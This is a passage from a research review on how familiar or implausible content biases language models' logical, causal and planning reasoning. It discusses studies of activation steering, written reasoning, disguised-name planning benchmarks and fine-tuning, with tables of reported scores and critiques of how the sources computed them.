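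Of 15 valid forms of syllogism, GPT-2 Medium scored at least 60% on four, and the circuit worked for all four. Kim and colleagues found similar patterns in Llama 3.2 1B and in the larger Pythia models they tested, and a variant in two small Qwen2.5 models. But a model can suppress the repeated term without checking validity. Given "All A are B" and "All C are B", such a model might complete "all A are" with "C", although this does not follow. The study used only valid forms, so it does not show whether the circuit could distinguish valid forms from invalid ones.

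### Steering as a remedy

Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) used steering to reduce the bias without retraining in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*. They generated about 16,000 syllogisms from WordNet categories and tested eight small models. They averaged a model's activations on problems it judged correctly, subtracted the average for those it got wrong, and added the difference, multiplied by a factor α, to its activations on new problems. This factor could be positive or negative, and they report the best value for each model.

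No fixed α helped Llama 3.2 3B or Qwen2.5-3B when they answered without worked examples. A negative α generally raised accuracy on valid arguments, and a positive α generally raised it on invalid ones. The researchers therefore developed K-CAST, which chooses the sign for each problem. It finds the training problems with the most similar activations and checks whether most of them are valid. In the table below, the first four rows use a fixed α and the last two use K-CAST.

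| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Content effect before | Content effect after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.17 | 73.56 | 44.04 | 6.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.27 | 85.10 | 30.77 | 14.04 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.00 | 83.27 | 8.46 | 1.92 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.85 | 89.90 | 5.39 | 0.96 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.79 | 92.60 | 17.50 | 4.04 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 85.29 | 85.28 | 7.12 | 5.19 |

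These content effects, given in percentage points, are not comparable with Bertolazzi and colleagues' figures, even if those are multiplied by 100. Valentino and colleagues average two gaps in accuracy, one between plausible and implausible arguments and one between valid and invalid arguments of equal plausibility. A model that called everything valid would score 0 on the first gap and 100 on the second, for an average of 50. Part of the improvement may therefore come from correcting a general tendency to answer "valid" or "invalid", especially since α shifts accuracy from one kind of argument to the other. The competition described in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) uses a similar measure.

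To choose the sign, K-CAST predicts whether the argument is valid by comparing it with labelled examples, then pushes the model towards that answer. The 15-point gain for Llama 3.2 3B suggests that its activations contained information about validity that wasn't reflected in its answers. Because K-CAST makes the prediction, the gain does not show that the model itself became better at using that information.

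The side effects of steering varied by model. Steering increased perplexity on English text, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the text, by 2% for Llama 3.2 1B, 4% for Qwen2.5-7B and 8.6% for Gemma 2 9B. On PrOntoQA, which the researchers had not used to make the vectors, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 53.6% for Llama and from 53.6% to 56.4% for Qwen, but fell from 62.2% to 52.2% for Gemma. Gemma also dropped from 92.0% to 85.6% on Rulebreakers, which tests whether models can recognise when formal logic and sensible factual inference diverge.

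In a follow-up, *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026) used a different target for each problem. They paired syllogisms in ordinary words with versions in letters, and trained small networks to predict a model's activations on a letter version from its activations on the worded one. They then blended these predictions into the model's middle layers. Their score multiplies accuracy by one minus the accuracy gap between problems where belief and logic agree and problems where they conflict. Averaged over six models, the score rose from 58.1 to 97.0 out of 100.

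This steering seems to do more than remove content. Qwen2.5-7B got 83.3% of the letter versions right, but about 96% of the worded syllogisms after steering. Maraia and colleagues had trained the steering networks to move the model's activations towards those for letter problems with the same validity and away from those with the opposite validity, using only problems the model had solved. The networks may have learned to recognise valid arguments themselves. At the usual strength, steering raised perplexity by no more than 5%. It also lowered accuracy on general exam questions, more for factual subjects such as geography than for algebra and formal logic, so users might want to switch it off when they need facts.

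### Other explanations of the overlap

The shared part of the validity and plausibility vectors might reflect affirmation more than belief, since "valid" and "true" are both affirmative answers. If a model has a general direction for affirming something, both vectors would contain it, and either could turn a negative answer into a positive one. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) reports that steering along truth directions worked about equally well whether the answers were "yes" and "no" or "true" and "false". When the wording of the answers was unrestricted, they sometimes switched to "Sí" or "Nein".

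Bertolazzi and colleagues' controls do not rule this out, because neither "hypernym" (a broader term) nor "harmless" is clearly a way of saying yes. A better control would be a true-or-false question unrelated to plausibility, such as whether a sentence contains a plural noun. A general direction for affirmation would not by itself explain why models with more overlap tend to have larger content effects, but that association is fairly weak.

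A truth direction may also depend on the layer, task and prompt used to find it. Poulis and colleagues trained classifiers on simple factual statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". In some early layers, these classifiers labelled true negated statements as false and false ones as true. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. Bertolazzi and colleagues used late layers and included negative statements, so it probably does not affect their result. But Poulis and colleagues also found that the directions changed with the type of task and with whether the prompt asked the model to assess correctness, so the cosine of about 0.6 might differ for other tasks and prompts.

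Successful steering does not identify a unique direction either. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, used two methods to make vectors for traits such as positive sentiment. In one model, the two sentiment vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54, yet steering with either produced text with similar sentiment scores. The test compared the vectors' effects only with each other, so two vectors that both did very little would also pass. Still, many different vectors can lead to the same output, because some changes in activations do not affect what later layers compute.

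Steering can also work by pushing a model into a state it would never reach on its own. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) steered one model to put verbs into the past tense and another to translate English into Spanish. They needed vectors 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural change in activations, and vectors of natural size had little effect. This objection applies less to Bertolazzi and colleagues' cross-steering, because they added their vectors at the original length, which is the natural difference between the two groups.

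None of these experiments shows where the overlap comes from. Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that models learn to associate validity with truth because they see few valid arguments with false premises in training, but did not test this. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, showed that a very small model can develop a truth direction if true statements tend to appear near other true statements in its training data. This could explain where the plausibility direction comes from, but not why it overlaps with validity.

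The results may not extend to the strongest models, whose internals outside researchers usually cannot examine. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) compared 14 models and found belief effects of less than 2 percentage points in the best and up to 46.9 points in weaker ones.

Nor are the syllogisms about events. "Some dogs are canines" is a fact about categories, and nothing happens in it.

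Researchers could run a closer test by steering a model along directions like those of Lepori and colleagues, which separate probable events from impossible ones, and checking whether its judgment of the fire-alarm arguments changes. To find out whether pre-training caused the overlap, they would also have to vary the training text, for example by training otherwise identical models on different proportions of valid arguments with implausible conclusions.

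## What written reasoning and newer models change

Most users can't change a language model's activations, but they can ask it to write out its reasoning before it answers. Developers have trained some newer models, called reasoning models, to do this at length without being asked. Writing out the steps can make a model rely less on the shortcut, but the steps can also repeat it.

In the contradictory fire-alarm argument, the premises are that people fall asleep if the alarm rings and that it rings. A model that answers immediately has to weigh this rule against what it has learned about alarms in a single prediction. If it first copies out the rule and the fact, the words "fall asleep" appear just before the conclusion, so the model is likely to repeat them. Each step then requires applying only one stated rule. Even the GPT-3 model that Saparov and He tested got most such steps right when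 the content was meaningless.

But the model still predicts every step from all the text before it, including the words "fire alarm". The probability of an answer is

P(answer | question) = Σ P(steps | question) × P(answer | steps, question)

where the sum covers all the steps the model might write. Familiar content can affect either factor. It can make the model write steps that lead to the plausible conclusion, or it can pull the answer away from steps that were correct. Gui and Ji therefore set two conditions for unbiased written reasoning: the steps must capture the logical structure of the question, and the answer must depend only on the steps. They point out that current models often violate the second condition by relying heavily on the original question.

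Maraia and colleagues observed the first kind of failure. They asked models to judge syllogisms step by step and ignore plausibility, but the models often wrote logical-looking steps that justified the believable answer. In one case, a model relied on the fact that birds are not cows. They limited responses to 512 tokens, so reasoning models, which may write thousands, could behave differently. Bertolazzi and colleagues, by contrast, found that written reasoning reduced the content effect in nine of ten models.

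### Written steps and worked examples

On PrOntoQA, written reasoning helped Gui and Ji's models most when the content contradicted common knowledge. The scores are percentages, and the last column gives the difference between the scores on familiar and contradictory content.

| Model and prompt | Familiar | Meaningless | Contradictory | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, direct answer | 83.50 | 78.00 | 61.25 | 22.25 |
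| GPT-4o-mini, written reasoning | 87.00 | 80.05 | 74.00 | 13.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini, written reasoning and worked examples | 85.75 | 74.05 | 70.05 | 15.70 |
| GPT-4o, direct answer | 85.00 | 78.25 | 67.00 | 18.00 |
| GPT-4o, written reasoning | 86.50 | 80.50 | 80.25 | 6.25 |
| GPT-4o, written reasoning and worked examples | 86.50 | 80.00 | 73.50 | 13.00 |

Both models gained about 13 points on contradictory questions and no more than 3.5 on the others. With written reasoning, GPT-4o did as well on contradictory questions as on meaningless ones, so the conflict with common knowledge no longer seemed to lower its score. It still did about 6 points better when the content was familiar.

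Adding worked examples to the prompt undid part of this gain. Gui and Ji suggest that the examples introduced spurious correlations. If the examples had familiar content, for instance, they would have shown the model problems in which world knowledge leads to the right answer. GPT-4o's scores fit this explanation, because only its accuracy on contradictory questions fell noticeably. GPT-4o-mini lost 6 points on meaningless questions and 4 on contradictory ones, which looks more like a general loss of accuracy, though a 4-point change could also be chance.

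On the causal questions in CLadder, written reasoning raised GPT-4o-mini's scores on familiar, contradictory and meaningless ones from 56–59% to 65–70%. Adding worked examples then lowered all three scores by 2 or 3 points. The examples raised GPT-4o's scores on familiar and meaningless questions by about as much and did not change its score on contradictory questions.

Worked examples did not help with syllogisms either. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, 14 models averaged 82.7% without examples and 79.1% with four, although one of the four was designed to warn against judging by plausibility. Asking the models to think step by step made no significant difference, but every prompt also told them to respond with exactly one word, so some may not have written any steps.

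### Causal judgments without familiar names

Written reasoning can also make a model's judgments steadier when nobody can say which answer is correct. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) tested more than 20 models on problems in which either of two independent causes can produce an effect, as smoke or a test can set off a fire alarm. The models rated how likely one of these three events was, given information about the others. The problems did not state how common the causes were or how strongly they acted, so the researchers examined the pattern of answers across 11 questions.

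One such pattern is explaining away. If the alarm rang and there was no test, smoke is a likely cause. If there was a test, it already accounts for the ringing, so smoke becomes less likely. The size of this effect is

EA = P(smoke | alarm, no test) − P(smoke | alarm, test)

Suppose there is smoke half the time, and the alarm rings whenever there is smoke or a test, and never otherwise. Then the first probability is 1, the second is 0.5, and EA is 0.5. The 48 students in the human comparison group averaged about 0.1, and most of the models scored higher. When nothing is known about the alarm, learning of a test should not change the estimate for smoke. Most models' estimates followed this rule, but the students often let one cause influence their estimate of the other.

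Dettki and colleagues tested whether models rely on familiar content by replacing the names of the events with random ten-character strings. They also added irrelevant text to some prompts and compared direct answers with written reasoning, which gave eight combinations. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed almost the same patterns in all eight. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite varied considerably when it answered directly but was much steadier with written reasoning, as were several other models. The study did not test stated causes that contradict common knowledge, so a model that gave steady answers here could still falter on them.

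### Implausible sentences and misleading words

A model must also work out what a sentence says before it can reason from it, and familiar events can interfere at this stage. Madhusudan, Chen and Emami tested this in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025), using sentences such as "The cat that the dog chased meowed", in which grammar alone determines who did what. Their benchmark, CenterBench, has 9,720 questions about 360 sentences, each with one to six nested clauses. Half of the sentences describe plausible events. In the other half, the nouns have swapped verbs, so that a doctor might patrol and a police officer might cross-examine someone.

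The researchers tested DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and then the same models with extended reasoning, or DeepSeek-R1 in the case of DeepSeek. Easy questions ask what someone did or who acted on them. Medium ones ask how many entities there are, or what the entity that was chased did. Hard ones ask what led to an action or what followed from it. Claude's scores, in percent, were:

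| Questions and number of nested clauses | Direct, plausible | Direct, implausible | Reasoning, plausible | Reasoning, implausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, 1 | 99.2 | 95.4 | 100.0 | 99.2 |
| Easy, 6 | 80.9 | 43.0 | 94.6 | 91.9 |
| Medium, 1 | 95.7 | 95.0 | 94.2 | 82.5 |
| Medium, 6 | 55.7 | 57.4 | 84.1 | 71.0 |
| Hard, 1 | 44.5 | 51.2 | 73.3 | 58.3 |
| Hard, 6 | 18.0 | 15.6 | 58.8 | 60.8 |

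When Claude answered directly, plausibility had little effect on its accuracy for short sentences but a large effect on easy questions about long ones. Extended reasoning cut the accuracy gap between plausible and implausible sentences on those easy questions from 38 points to less than 3. On medium questions, where there had been almost no gap, it created one of 9 to 18 points at every level of nesting. Reasoning raised Claude's accuracy overall but did not consistently reduce its dependence on plausible content. It helped Gemini and DeepSeek more on plausible sentences than on implausible ones.

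The models' written reasoning shows some of the ways this can happen. Gemini refused to identify who had read the mailman his rights, although the sentence made clear that it was the teacher. DeepSeek answered the same question correctly after 3,498 tokens of repetitive reasoning, while Claude needed 601. On a simple counting question, Claude and DeepSeek both found the right number of entities and then expressed doubt about it.

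Madhusudan and colleagues also report that when Claude answered directly, the median gap between its scores on plausible and implausible sentences was 26.8 points. Their detailed scores imply an average gap of only about 8 points, so they may have calculated the median from the size of each gap, regardless of which kind of sentence Claude did better on. The two kinds also differ in more than plausibility, because GPT-4 wrote the plausible sentences, while a program assembled the implausible ones, some with rare verbs such as "echolocated".

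Interference can also occur when the problem is trivial. In *Semantic Deception* (De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues, 2025), models had to solve addition problems in which words stood for digits and signs. With one set of definitions, "what is the capital of France, answer in one word" means 34825 + 6071. From easiest to hardest, the versions used random letters, unrelated words, ordinary statements, requests for a long answer, and questions with a one-word answer.

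Accuracy fell from the easiest version to the hardest, from 94% to 40% for GPT-4o, from 100% to 88% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 96% to 40% for DeepSeek-R1. The reasoning model o1 got every sum right on all but the hardest version, where it scored 94%. On that version, o1 answered the question about the words instead of the sum in 6% of cases and R1 did so in 10%, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 never did.

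De Leeuw and colleagues suggest that written reasoning may draw a model towards the misleading meaning by repeating the words. R1's results fit this idea, but o1 scored 54 points higher than GPT-4o on the hardest version. Each version had only five sums, which each model solved ten times, so all of o1's and R1's answers to the disguised questions could have come from a single sentence. The table also gives GPT-4o and R1 the same accuracy on four of the five versions, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

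### High accuracy and the remaining gap

The 14-model study of syllogisms reports overall accuracy separately from the effect of plausibility. It started from 40 arguments and added versions with invented words, with the premises in reverse order, and with both changes, making 160. An argument counted as congruent if it was valid with a believable conclusion or invalid with an unbelievable one, and incongruent otherwise. The table gives percentages for nine of the models, averaged over four kinds of prompt and three randomness settings.

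| Model | Overall accuracy | Valid arguments accepted | Congruent | Incongruent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.3 | 98.6 | 100.0 | 98.6 | 1.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 99.6 | 92.1 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95.8 | 91.6 | 99.7 | 91.8 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Instruct | 79.4 | 88.9 | 75.5 | 83.4 | −7.9 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 72.7 | 42.8 | 86.3 | 58.3 | 28.0 |
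| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.8 | 46.7 | 85.3 | 53.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.4 | 93.1 | 61.7 | 75.4 | −13.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.2 | 16.2 | 82.0 | 35.2 | 46.9 |

The largest gaps probably reflect a habit of answering "incorrect" more than an effect of belief. The study counts conclusions with invented words as unbelievable, which puts 122 of the 160 conclusions in that group. The study's totals imply that 64 of the 82 congruent arguments are invalid, but only 20 of the 78 incongruent ones are. A model that rejected every argument would therefore score 78% on congruent arguments and 26% on incongruent ones, a gap of 52 points, without considering plausibility. Llama 3.2 3B came close to this, accepting only 16% of valid arguments. A model that accepted every argument would have a gap of −52 points, and the two models with negative gaps did accept too many.

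Bertolazzi and colleagues' measure of the content effect avoids this problem. But neither a tendency to say yes or no nor plausibility can produce a large gap in a model that is right 99% of the time. The two Gemini models make very few errors of either kind on syllogisms this simple. DeepSeek V3.1 still made nearly all its mistakes by rejecting valid arguments whose conclusions were unbelievable or meaningless.

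The study also concludes that the best models are poor at judging plausibility, because their answers matched its believability labels only about 52% of the time. But the models were asked only about validity, and a model that answered every question correctly would match those labels in 82 of 160 cases, or 51%.

A 2026 competition on syllogisms, which *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* describes, combines accuracy and the content effect (CE) in one score:

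score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE))

If accuracy and content effect are both in percent, a system with 95% accuracy and a content effect of 5 scores 34, while one with 85% accuracy and no content effect scores 85. The formula strongly favors a small content effect, so readers can't tell from the score alone how many arguments a system judged correctly.

### Planning with disguised names

Planning problems provide a longer record of how models perform without familiar content. In Blocksworld, a classic test, a planner rearranges stacks of blocks by picking up, putting down, stacking and unstacking one block at a time. Mystery Blocksworld, introduced in 2022, keeps the rules but changes the names, so "pick up" might become "attack" and one block might "crave" another instead of being on top of it. The new version is no harder for a conventional planning program, because the program uses only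 the rules.

Language models did much worse on the disguised version. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, gave several models 300 four-block puzzles. GPT-4.1 solved 92% with the normal names and 18% with the disguised names, and Llama 3.3 70B solved 40% and 2%. The reasoning model QwQ-32B solved 96% and 35%, but its reasoning on the disguised version was more than four times as long as on the normal one, at about 16,000 tokens.

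QwQ's accuracy also varied with the disguise, from 5% to 47%. It did worst with names that belong together in another setting, such as "plant" and "harvest", and better with unrelated names. A familiar relationship between the new names apparently made it harder to learn the relationship given by the rules. When the names were random strings, QwQ recognised the puzzle as Blocksworld and needed only about 2,000 tokens. A good score with random strings may therefore come partly from memory.

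Kharlapenko and colleagues also found a possible reason long reasoning helps. They recorded QwQ's activations for the disguised action names as it worked. Over about the first 7,000 tokens, the activations for the same action under different names grew more alike. When they inserted activations from later, successful reasoning into the early stages of new problems, accuracy rose from 33% to as much as 43%. The model QwQ was based on showed a similar change when it read QwQ's reasoning. Using a word according to the new rules for thousands of tokens seems to give it a new meaning inside the model, even without special training.

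Disguising only some of the names has a smaller effect. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, replaced a growing share of the names in the same 40 Blocksworld problems with meaningless ones. Qwen2.5-72B, a model from 2024, solved 67.5% with the original names, 62.5% with a quarter replaced, 47.5% with half replaced and 40% with all replaced. It never refused to try, but its plans failed more often because they contained more badly formed or impossible actions.

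More reasoning can compensate for misleading names. *EvoPlan* (2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes and repairs plans. With Qwen3-32B, the system had the most trouble with misleading English names and needed a larger token allowance to match an earlier method's 70% success rate. A smaller allowance was enough with the larger gpt-oss-120b.

The strongest models now lose far less accuracy when familiar names are replaced. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks of eight kinds, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. They also made a second version of the tasks, with every name replaced by a random string. They counted a task as solved only if a program confirmed that the plan worked.

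| Model | Normal names | Random strings | Change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −40.8 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −25.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −11.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −12.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −5.7 |

The best conventional planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234 tasks in each version. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more than that with normal names and nearly as many without them. But a more capable model does not always depend less on names. GPT-5 solved 44 more tasks than Gemini 2.5 Pro with normal names, but its score dropped by 34 more tasks without them.

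Memory of well-known puzzles does not seem to explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's result. In its written reasoning, the model often identified four of the eight kinds of task, including Blocksworld, from their structure alone, but it never identified the other four. With random strings in place of normal names, it solved 7 fewer tasks in each group, out of 104 and 141 respectively. Some of this difference may be chance, since it solved 4 more transport tasks with random strings.

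The number of solved tasks also understates the effect of the names. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote considerably more reasoning when the names were meaningless and sometimes reached its 65,536-token limit. A user who set a lower limit to save money might therefore see a larger drop in accuracy.

### Models released in 2026

The most recent direct comparison of familiar and meaningless content appears to be the planning scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in 2026. But planning is a different task from judging validity, and random strings do not contradict anything. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of familiar, meaningless and contradictory content, like Gui and Ji's, for a model released in 2026. Gui and Ji's figures for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, do not show how well current models do. The results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the best models now make few such errors on short deductions,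 but that errors are more likely when problems are longer or reasoning is tightly limited.

Tests of related biases give mixed results. *DERELAB* (2026) examines whether models withdraw a conclusion when new information undermines it. Extended reasoning suppressed the bias in Qwen3-32B. GPT-5-mini identified that the information weakened the conclusion 95.4% of the time, but gave the correct revised answer only 20.3% of the time. Identifying relevant evidence is evidently not enough, because the answer must also depend on that evidence, which is Gui and Ji's second condition.

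*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested newer models that could search for information for confirmation bias, a tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. It found effects of 42.0 and 43.5 percentage points in two versions of GPT-5.6, but no detectable effect in Anthropic's Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. These models may also differ in how much plausibility affects their logical judgments, but a search task cannot show this, because models are supposed to use real-world evidence when searching but only the premises when judging logic.

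## What fine-tuning on familiar examples teaches

Unlike prompts and written reasoning, fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, so training on enough deduction problems with correct answers seems like a more direct way to teach logic. If the problems are familiar, though, the model can also get the right answers from memory, so only tests with unfamiliar content would show what it had learned.

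### Perfect scores on familiar questions

Gui and Ji fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small model with about 3 billion parameters, on familiar questions from PrOntoQA or CLadder. They trained some versions to give only the answer and others to write out the reasoning first. The training set contained 100 questions, 200 questions or 90% of the data. The scores below are percentages.

| Benchmark and training text | Training questions | Familiar | Meaningless | Contradictory |
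|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA, answers only | 100 | 99.75 | 71.25 | 61.50 |
| PrOntoQA, answers only | 200 | 100.00 | 70.50 | 62.50 |
| PrOntoQA, answers only | 90% of data | 100.00 | 77.25 | 58.00 |
| PrOntoQA, written reasoning | 100 | 99.50 | 79.00 | 70.75 |
| PrOntoQA, written reasoning | 200 | 100.00 | 80.25 | 75.00 |
| PrOntoQA, written reasoning | 90% of data | 100.00 | 83.75 | 74.00 |
| CLadder, answers only | 100 | 67.60 | 55.57 | 60.10 |
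| CLadder, answers only | 200 | 70.48 | 66.11 | 68.85 |
| CLadder, answers only | 90% of data | 90.29 | 80.08 | 86.54 |
| CLadder, written reasoning | 100 | 67.98 | 62.70 | 68.85 |
| CLadder, written reasoning | 200 | 68.65 | 66.11 | 68.85 |
| CLadder, written reasoning | 90% of data | 95.38 | 88.09 | 95.67 |

Fine-tuning on 100 PrOntoQA questions was enough for an almost perfect score on familiar content, and more questions did little for contradictory or meaningless content. From 100 questions to the full set, the gap between familiar and contradictory content grew from 38.25 to 42 points with answers only and shrank from 28.75 to 26 points with written reasoning. The gap between familiar and meaningless content shrank from 28.5 to 22.75 points with answers only and from 20.5 to 16.25 points with written reasoning. The scores are consistent with test sets of 400 questions, and at that size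 chance alone could account for all of these changes.

The full set was far larger than 100 questions. Gui and Ji describe 200 questions as no more than 5% of the data, so 90% of the data must be at least 3,600 questions. Every version trained for up to 3,200 steps with four questions per step, so a model given 100 questions could train on each one 128 times. The larger set therefore added new questions without adding training time.

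But those questions may not have been very new, since PrOntoQA's true ontologies cover only a few topics. A model that has memorised that tabbies are furry and Mersenne primes are real numbers can answer without the rules in the question. A hundred questions may cover most of these facts, and several thousand more would then mainly repeat them. More questions of this kind didn't help in the experiment, but training on thousands of different topics might.

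After training on the full set, the version that wrote out its reasoning scored 16 points higher on contradictory questions than the version that gave only answers. The training text goes through the rules one by one, for example from tabby to cat to feline, so the model practices copying rules from the question. But the same chains recur throughout the familiar questions, so a model could instead learn to recite them.

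After fine-tuning on the full set with answers only, Qwen2.5-3B got every familiar question right but did no better on the other two kinds than GPT-4o-mini did without fine-tuning or written reasoning. Gui and Ji do not report Qwen2.5-3B's scores on the three kinds of content before fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning created the remaining gap between familiar and other content, widened it or failed to close it.

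### A benchmark where the gap closed

On CLadder, by contrast, training on the full set with written reasoning raised accuracy on contradictory questions from 68.85% to 95.67%, slightly above the accuracy on familiar ones. With answers only, accuracy on contradictory questions was 3.75 points lower than on familiar ones. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since the percentages imply about 1,040 questions of each kind, but it is small compared with the 42-point gap on PrOntoQA.

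Gui and Ji attribute the contrast to stronger pre-training biases in PrOntoQA. The training questions also differ in whether common knowledge is enough to answer them. For example, knowing what alarm clocks do is not enough to answer the CLadder question about a husband who sets one, because the answer depends on which of two percentages is larger. The training text for that question lists the causal links, identifies the type of question, writes the question as a formula, collects the probabilities, simplifies the formula and calculates 0.51 − 0.42 = 0.09. The result is positive, so the answer is yes.

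Scores on CLadder were lowest for meaningless content, about 7 points below the other two types of content when answers included written reasoning. The meaningless strings may be hard to process, or the sets may contain different mixtures of questions. Conflict with common knowledge cannot be the cause, since the content is meaningless.

In the CLadder scores, 68.85% appears three times for contradictory content and 66.11% twice for meaningless content, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. The comparison rests mainly on the results for the full set, which do not have this problem.

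The high scores on the contradictory questions show that the model no longer depended on the story. These questions did not test whether it could handle a new causal structure or unfamiliar wording, because they put new events into the kinds of question it had practised.

### Renamed variables and new wording

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) had already tested fine-tuned models on changes of this sort in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, which introduced the Corr2Cause benchmark. The benchmark has about 208,000 questions on what correlations imply about causes. Each question describes how two to six variables are correlated, states that no other variables are involved, and gives a causal claim to accept or reject.

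For example, suppose A and B are each correlated with C but not with each other. If C caused either of them, A and B would be correlated too. So A and B must both cause C, and the claim "A directly causes C" is valid. If we know only that A and B are correlated, the claim "A directly causes B" is invalid, because B might cause A.

Only about 15% of the claims in the test set are valid, so a model that rejected everything would be right 85% of the time. Jin and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which combines the share of accepted claims that are valid (precision) with the share of valid claims that the model accepts (recall):

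F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that accepted every claim would score 26.4 out of 100. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4 scored 29.1, and the best of the 17 models tested scored 33.4.

Fine-tuning on more than 200,000 questions greatly raised the scores. The researchers then made two changes to the test. They reworded the causal claim without changing its meaning, and they reversed the alphabet, so that A became Z and B became Y.

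| Fine-tuned model | F1, original test | F1, reworded claims | F1, renamed variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large, already trained on inference tasks | 94.7 | 55.5 | 67.9 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 92.9 | 52.2 | 49.5 |
| GPT-2 | 89.2 | 56.8 | 31.7 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 85.5 | 65.0 | 47.0 |

After the renaming, GPT-2 did little better than a model that accepts everything. Familiar events cannot explain this, because single letters have no everyday causes or effects.

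Alphabetical order is a possible explanation. To prevent circular causation, Jin and colleagues generated graphs in which causal links ran only from earlier variables to later ones. If the letters kept that order in the questions, "B causes A" could never be valid. A model could then reject many claims without considering the correlations, but reversing the alphabet would make it reject valid claims. RoBERTa-Large's errors fit this account. When it accepted a claim about an indirect cause, it was still right 83–91% of the time, but it recognised only 18–30% of the valid ones. The drop on reworded claims needs another explanation, such as dependence on the exact phrases used in training.

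These models are several generations old, and most were small even then. The finding still matters for fine-tuning because it shows that a model can depend completely on names or wording and still score well on a test set drawn from the same source as its training data. *Structured Thinking Matters*, a 2025 follow-up, cites the fine-tuned models' fragility as a reason to have models build an explicit causal structure instead.

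### The paradox of learning to reason

A fine-tuned model can also learn a shortcut that doesn't depend on names or phrases. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained BERT on simple logic problems about Alice, with facts like "Alice is smart" and rules like "If smart, evil". The task was to decide whether these proved that Alice had some other quality. A program picked the adjectives at random from a list of 150, so their meanings gave no clue to the answer.

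Zhang and colleagues set BERT's parameters by hand to show that it could solve these problems. One layer read the text, and each later layer carried out one step of deduction. This version solved every problem that needed ten or fewer steps. It was still unclear whether ordinary training would find such a solution.

The training problems came from two programs. One picked facts and rules first and then worked out the answers. The other decided which qualities Alice had and then added facts and rules consistent with that choice. Both programs could produce any problem of the permitted size, but each produced some problems more often than the other did. The table gives BERT's accuracy, in percent, on problems of different lengths.

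| Trained on | Tested on | Two steps | Four steps | Six steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Answers first | Answers first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Answers first | Rules first | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

The rules of logic are the same whichever program generates a problem, so a model that had learned to deduce should have passed all four tests. Training on a mixture of both kinds of problem did not fix the failure either. On six-step problems, BERT got 95.6% right when the test used the same mixture, but only 55.2% when the researchers slightly altered one of the programs to allow more alternative proofs.

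BERT used the number of rules as one cue to the answer. Adding a rule can make new conclusions provable but never makes an old one unprovable, so problems with more rules tend to have the answer "true". This was the answer to 92.7% of the rules-first problems with 80 rules. When the researchers trained BERT on a new set in which the number of rules gave almost no information about the answer, its accuracy on the six-step problems from the other program rose from 57.3% to 68.1%.

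Removing every such cue is impractical. Among problems with 15 facts, the answer was "true" for 90.8%. That share rose to 97.5% for those that also had rules of a certain average length, and to 99.1% for those that had exactly 58 rules as well. Balancing true and false answers within that last group alone would have required generating at least 56 times as many problems. There may also be other cues that no one has looked for.

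The study used a small model from 2018 that answered without writing any steps, so it is weak evidence of how well current models deduce. But it does show that a training set can contain shortcuts even when its words are meaningless. Replacing events with symbols, which a later section discusses, keeps a model from using what it knows about those events but doesn't change the number of rules.

### Training questions with misleading partners

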